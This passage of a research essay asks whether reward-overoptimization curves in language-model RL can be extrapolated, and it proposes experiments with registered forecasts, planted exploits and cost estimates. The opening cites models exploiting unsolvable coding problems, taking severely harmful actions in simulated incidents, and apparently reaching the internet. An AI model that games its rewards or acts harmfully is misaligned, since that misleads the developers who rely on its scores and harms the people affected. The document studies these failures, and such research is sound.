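Developers regularly compare each new model with its predecessors, and these comparisons can look like evidence about scale. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model used an exploit on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of all previous models. Anthropic also simulated one of its own incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

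None of these comparisons varies the size of the policy while keeping the reward fixed, which Raychev and colleagues did with much smaller models. Anthropic changed its environments and safety training between these models, and it suspects that such changes explain why biased reasoning declined. The decline therefore does not show that more capable policies exploit their rewards less. For the same reason, the serious incidents of 2026 do not show that larger models generally exploit their rewards more.

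### What developers have not published

The table compares what a test of the curves would need with what these publications provide.

| Needed for a test | What developers have reported |
|---|---|
| Gold reward at several checkpoints | No curve; exploit rates and the grader gap instead |
| KL from a fixed reference policy | No values |
| Length of training | Partial indications, such as a three-day rollback |
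| A reward that stays the same | Repairs to environments between and during runs |
| Several policy sizes with one reward | No comparison |
| Repeated runs with the same recipe | No comparison |

Developers could fill in part of this table from records they already have. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs that a model had reached the internet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data and count how often similar incidents occurred. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes. Such counts would give an exploit rate for each checkpoint. Measuring gold reward would take more work, because someone would also have to judge the quality of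 every response the classifier did not flag.

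## Which experiments would test the extrapolation?

Only frontier developers can fill some gaps in the published record, but outside researchers could run many of the necessary experiments on open models. Five tests would cover the main doubts: whether the start of a run predicts the rest, whether results from small policies predict results from large ones, whether coefficients transfer between training recipes, whether independent measures of quality agree, and whether short runs reveal the exploits that will appear in long runs. In each test, researchers should publish their forecasts before collecting the data, so they cannot adjust the forecasts to fit the results.

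### Registering a forecast

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a preprint by an independent author, offers a template for this. Canale studied how the effort needed to correct unwanted behavior grows with model size. He or she fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and counted the training examples needed to bring each behavior below a target rate. The behaviors included giving false answers and agreeing with whatever view the user stated (sycophancy). Canale deposited the protocol, code, data and decision rule in a public registry before scoring any model on the test questions.

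The rule describes the compute needed as N^α, where N is the number of parameters. Correction counts as relatively easier with size only if the whole confidence interval for α lies below 0.9, and as relatively harder only if the whole interval lies above 1.1. If the interval crosses either boundary, the result is undetermined. This was the result for sycophancy, where the estimate was 0.89 and the interval ran from 0.52 to 1.27.

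The sycophancy result also shows the danger of relying on one run at the largest size. The registered run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the next two smaller sizes. Canale then added two runs with new random seeds, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples. Canale reported the extra runs as a deviation from the plan and kept the registered analysis as the main result.

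The 67 main runs took 68 GPU-hours, and computing for the whole project cost about $360. The cost was low because Canale trained small adapters on at most a few thousand examples and scored two-choice questions. None of the runs used reinforcement learning or measured overoptimization, and the Qwen2.5 models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size. Canale registered a method of analysis and a decision rule. A test of the gold-reward curves should also register numerical predictions, such as the gold reward at several values of KL, with an interval for each.

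### Ten times the KL and ten times the steps

Researchers could train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 500 steps, measure gold reward at about ten checkpoints, and register a forecast of gold reward for the rest of the run. They would then continue training to at least 5,000 steps and at least ten times the KL from the original policy measured at step 500. Both conditions matter because a KL penalty can hold KL steady while training continues. The reward model, reference policy and settings have to stay the same throughout.

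A similar test has succeeded in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to the loss of a set of models, then trained five more with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the forecast. Loss usually falls smoothly, but a measure that changes abruptly can be much harder to predict. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a standard fit to small language models underestimated a larger model's accuracy on school math problems by 13 percentage points, when the true accuracy was only 25.9%. Adding models with up to a tenth of the larger model's compute to the fit reduced the error by one point. The smaller models had scored near zero, so their results showed almost no trend to extrapolate.

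The registered forecasts should include the logarithmic formula, its log(1 + d) variant, the parabola, the power law, a curve that levels off, and the simple assumption that gold reward stays at its last measured value. Another candidate is a neural network that learns to extrapolate. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one on the records of open models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. A version for gold reward would need training on many complete gold-reward curves.

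How well the test separates the formulas depends on where the early data end. Suppose both curves have the same peak. If the early data end at half the peak distance, ten times the KL brings the policy to 1.6 times the peak distance, where the logarithmic formula predicts 86% of the peak gain and the parabola predicts 66%. If the early data end at the peak, ten times the KL brings the policy to 3.2 times the peak distance. There, both formulas predict a result worse than the initial policy, by about half the peak gain for the logarithmic formula and 3.7 times the peak gain for the parabola. Researchers should register a forecast at both distances.

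The peak is a poor target for a forecast because the curve is nearly flat there. On the logarithmic curve, moving 10% past the peak distance lowers the gain by only 0.5%. A better target is the KL at which the policy has lost a fifth of its peak gain, which is about 2.9 times the KL at the peak. Around that point, a 10% change in distance changes the gain by about 9% of its peak value, so the same gold measurements locate it much more precisely.

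An experiment could train five runs with different seeds and forecast each run's final gold reward from its own early data, with a 95% interval. If the intervals are accurate, two or more of the five results will fall outside them only about 2% of the time, so that outcome would count against extrapolation. It would also count against extrapolation if the forecasts had a larger average error at the later checkpoints than assuming that gold reward stays at its last measured value.

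### Seven policy sizes against one proxy

Canale's protocol calls for at least five model sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, but five are too few to predict the KL at the peak for the largest policy from the others. Suppose this KL follows a power law in policy size, with about 30% scatter around the trend. Fitting the trend to four sizes and forecasting the fifth gives a 95% interval that extends a factor of 7.7 in each direction. Fitting it to six and forecasting the seventh reduces that factor to 3.1, which is still wide but would reveal a tenfold shift in the peak.

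Qwen2.5 has seven sizes in a suitable range. Researchers would train each one against the same proxy, with at least three seeds per size, including the largest. They would train the proxy on labeled responses from policies of every size. If the comparisons came only from the smallest policy, the proxy might do worse on larger policies just because their responses were unfamiliar.

Experimenters also need to choose the proxy before they see any policy results. Raychev and colleagues found that an intermediate checkpoint of a thinking judge could train better policies than a later, more accurate one, so a team that tried several checkpoints could pick the one that gave the result it expected. Repeating the experiment with a proxy of a different size would show whether the peak depends on policy size alone or on the ratio of policy size to proxy size.

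Some runs will end before gold reward peaks, so the researchers will know only that the peak comes after the last checkpoint. Treating that checkpoint as the peak would bias the trend. Canale had the same problem with runs that never reached their target and used a regression that accepts lower bounds as well as exact values.

A scaling law can fit well across all model sizes and still miss a change among the largest. In Canale's pilot, the exponent for correcting false answers was −0.05 across all seven sizes, 0.18 from 3 billion parameters upward and 0.63 from 7 billion upward. Researchers should therefore report the slope between neighboring sizes as well as the overall slope. The strongest evidence against extrapolation would be a peak in the largest policy at a much lower KL than forecast, because a developer relying on small policies would then train for too long. Reporting the peak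 in both KL and training steps would also help explain why existing size comparisons seem to conflict.

### One condition under several recipes

To find out whether coefficients transfer, researchers can keep the policy, proxy and gold reward model fixed and vary only the recipe. A reasonable set would have eight recipes:

- PPO, GRPO and online DPO with their usual settings
- PPO with a weak KL penalty and with a strong one
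- PPO with a higher learning rate
- PPO with a larger batch
- PPO with reference resets

They could then fit all the curves in three ways. The first uses the same α and β for every recipe, which takes two constants in total. The second also lets each recipe stretch the distance by its own factor, which takes nine. The third fits a separate α and β for each recipe, which takes 16. Comparing their errors on later checkpoints held out of the fit would show how much transfers between recipes. If the second does as well as the third, developers can reuse an old curve after estimating one number. If peak heights differ more between recipes than between seeds, stretching the distance cannot make the curves match.

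The effect of a design choice may depend on the baseline recipe. Khatri and colleagues reversed one design choice at a time in their finished ScaleRL recipe, running each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Higher precision in the last layer had raised the ceiling by 9 percentage points in an earlier recipe, but removing it from the finished one made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Testing the same changes on two baselines would reveal interactions like this.

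Adding best-of-n to the comparison takes little compute. Gao and colleagues estimated the average reward for every smaller n from one large set of responses, so they did not need new samples for each point on the curve.

### Four gold standards for the same responses

This test needs no extra training if researchers save the responses from each checkpoint. Two gold reward models, human judges and a program would all score the same responses for correctness. Math problems with an answer key would work well. If the program checked answers while people judged style, the curves could differ without any of them being wrong. At least half the checkpoints should come after the main gold reward model's score peaks, because its errors are most likely to matter there.

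The researchers should choose gold reward models that make different mistakes on a trial set, since even models from different developers can share errors. They can also add responses with known flaws and record how many each gold reward model detects at each stage of training. Canale recommends this kind of calibration but warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Canale's protocol also includes a scaled evaluator alongside a fixed one, which here would be a judge that grows with the policy. If the trend across policy sizes changes when the judge grows too, the fixed judge caused part of that trend.

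Experimenters could register in advance the criterion that all four measures lose a fifth of their peak gain at KL values within a factor of two of each other. If human judgments and the answer key show quality falling long before the gold reward models do, a curve fitted to those models would lead developers to train for too long. If the gold reward models' scores decline while the other two measures keep rising, the apparent overoptimization is at least partly measurement error.

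### What human labels cost

Suppose people compare responses from a trained policy with responses from a fixed opponent. To distinguish a 53% win rate from 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 2,200 comparisons

The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when both sides are equally likely to win. The number of verdicts needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

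| Win rate to distinguish from 50% | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |

With 80 comparisons, the follow-up by Raychev and colleagues could reliably detect only a win rate of about 65% or higher, so an inconclusive result is unsurprising.

Annotator errors further increase the number of comparisons needed. If a quarter of verdicts are reversed at random, a true win rate of 53% looks like 51.5%, and detecting it takes about 8,700 comparisons. Reusing prompts also increases the number needed. With four comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the 2,200 comparisons needed without annotator errors become about 3,500. Canale's sycophancy test had 2,000 items but only 55 underlying questions, and resampling those questions widened the confidence interval considerably.

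The easiest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare checkpoints directly. To find out whether quality has fallen since the peak, people can compare responses from the late and peak checkpoints on the same prompts, which takes about 2,200 comparisons. Comparing both checkpoints with a third policy and subtracting the win rates takes about 8,700 for the same precision.

Human labels for the whole policy-size test would still be expensive. Seven sizes, three seeds and eight checkpoints make 168 sets of responses, which need about 370,000 comparisons and would cost $370,000 at an assumed price of $1 each. It would be more practical to score everything with gold reward models and ask people to judge only three checkpoints from one run at the smallest size and three from one run at the largest, which takes about 13,000 comparisons.

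### Planted exploits

To test forecasts of sudden failures, researchers need exploits whose starting probability they know. For example, they could give full reward to any answer that opens with a particular sentence. For each prompt, they can calculate the policy's exact probability of writing that sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its individual tokens, even if the result is far too low to measure by sampling. They have to sample from the full distribution during training, because the common practice of discarding unlikely tokens could make the sentence impossible.

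A small design could use 256 responses per step, a pilot of 200 steps and a full run of 5,000. If the exploit's probability stays constant until it first appears, the two runs have these chances of finding it:

| Starting probability | Found in the pilot | Found in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5% | 72% |

Each probability needs about ten full runs, because onset varies so much by chance. Another ten runs with a corrected reward would show how gold reward changes without the exploit. One team should plant the exploits, and another should make the forecasts without knowing what the exploits are. Otherwise the test would be no harder than the one in *SimHack*, which involved only known exploits.

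The forecasting team should predict a range of onsets. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset, which is more useful to a cautious developer than the median. Their score penalizes each step that onset comes earlier than predicted four times as heavily as each step it comes later. On this score, their simulator was only slightly better than five real runs of the target recipe (0.079 against 0.083; lower is better), although it predicted the median much better.

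Researchers could also test warnings that come during a run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes the policy at each checkpoint and combines the results into a score. On average, the score crossed a threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before exploits reached a quarter of responses. The score added information beyond the current exploit rate. Such a warning could give a developer time to pause the run, but it would not help them decide beforehand how long to train.

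Hints might make rare exploits easier to study in short runs. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gives models partial help with hard problems, measures how accuracy rises with the amount of help, and uses those results to forecast accuracy without hints. Its forecast for the larger model was within 3 percentage points of the actual accuracy. Researchers could similarly tell a policy part of an exploit, measure how the exploit rate changes with the amount revealed, and extrapolate to the rate without hints. It would be useful to check this method on planted exploits with known probabilities, because EleutherAI's estimates of exploit rates from partial reasoning were far too low early in training.

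Extrapolation would fail this test if the blind forecasts missed the exploits that never appeared in the pilot, or if gold reward collapsed at a KL where the fitted curve predicted improvement. Passing would be less conclusive than failing, because a fixed sentence is much simpler than most real exploits. A second version could use flawed unit tests, which the policy would have to learn to manipulate.

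### What to log

A run can serve several of these tests if the researchers keep detailed records. At every checkpoint, they should save:

- KL from the original policy, per token and per response, with the estimator they used
- cumulative distance across successive saved policies
- the distribution of response lengths and the share of responses cut off at the limit
- every proxy and gold score in the evaluation sample, so that others can examine the tails
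- results for each prompt, including how often each known exploit appears
- the number of training steps, weight updates and sampled responses so far
- any change to the reward, the reference policy or the settings

They should store raw values, since Raychev and colleagues could not recover a reliable KL from their smoothed records. Saving the responses takes little space. Four 500-token responses to each of 2,000 prompts at 50 checkpoints come to about 0.8 gigabytes of text. About eight of the 8,000 responses at each checkpoint lie above the 99.9th percentile of proxy reward, so studying rarer scores would require larger samples at a few checkpoints.

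### Who could run the tests

Published runs give a rough estimate of the compute needed. Deng and colleagues trained on A100 GPUs for an average of about 230 steps per run, with about 256 responses per step. Based on the compute they report for each model size, a step takes about 0.2 GPU-hours with a 4-billion-parameter policy and 0.06 with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The estimates in the table scale compute in proportion to policy size and leave out gold scoring. This omission can be large, because evaluation took 45 to 71% of GPU time in Canale's pilot for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

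| Test | Example design | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the KL and steps | 4B policy, 5 runs of 5,000 steps | 5,000 A100-hours |
| Policy size | 0.5B to 72B, 3 seeds, 500 steps | 10,000 A100-hours |
| Recipes | 4B policy, 8 recipes, 3 seeds, 2,000 steps | 10,000 A100-hours |
| Gold standards | Responses saved from the other tests | None |
| Planted exploits | 0.6B policy, 40 runs of 5,000 steps | 12,000 A100-hours |

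At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training for each test would cost at most about $25,000, which a well-funded academic group could afford. The policies with 32 and 72 billion parameters also need many GPUs working together, so some groups would have to stop at 14 billion and accept a less precise estimate of the trend.

Long reasoning takes much more compute. The 100,000-GPU-hour ScaleRL run used about 13.5 GPU-hours per step, on newer GB200 GPUs. Khatri and colleagues put ProRL, a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, or 8 per step. Most universities could not repeat either run with five seeds. Khatri and colleagues also cite 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, with a single recipe.

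Only a frontier developer can test the curves on its own largest policies and production rewards. It could start with the gold standards test, since it may already have the checkpoints. To test a forecast, it would have to keep the reward fixed for one dedicated run instead of repairing it whenever an exploit appears.

The developer could do this without revealing its plans. Before training, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. After training, it would release the forecast and the gold-reward curve, with distance and gain expressed relative to the peak. Outsiders could then check the forecast without learning the model's size or its absolute scores. The developer should also state in advance how many runs it will include, so it cannot publish only the successful predictions.
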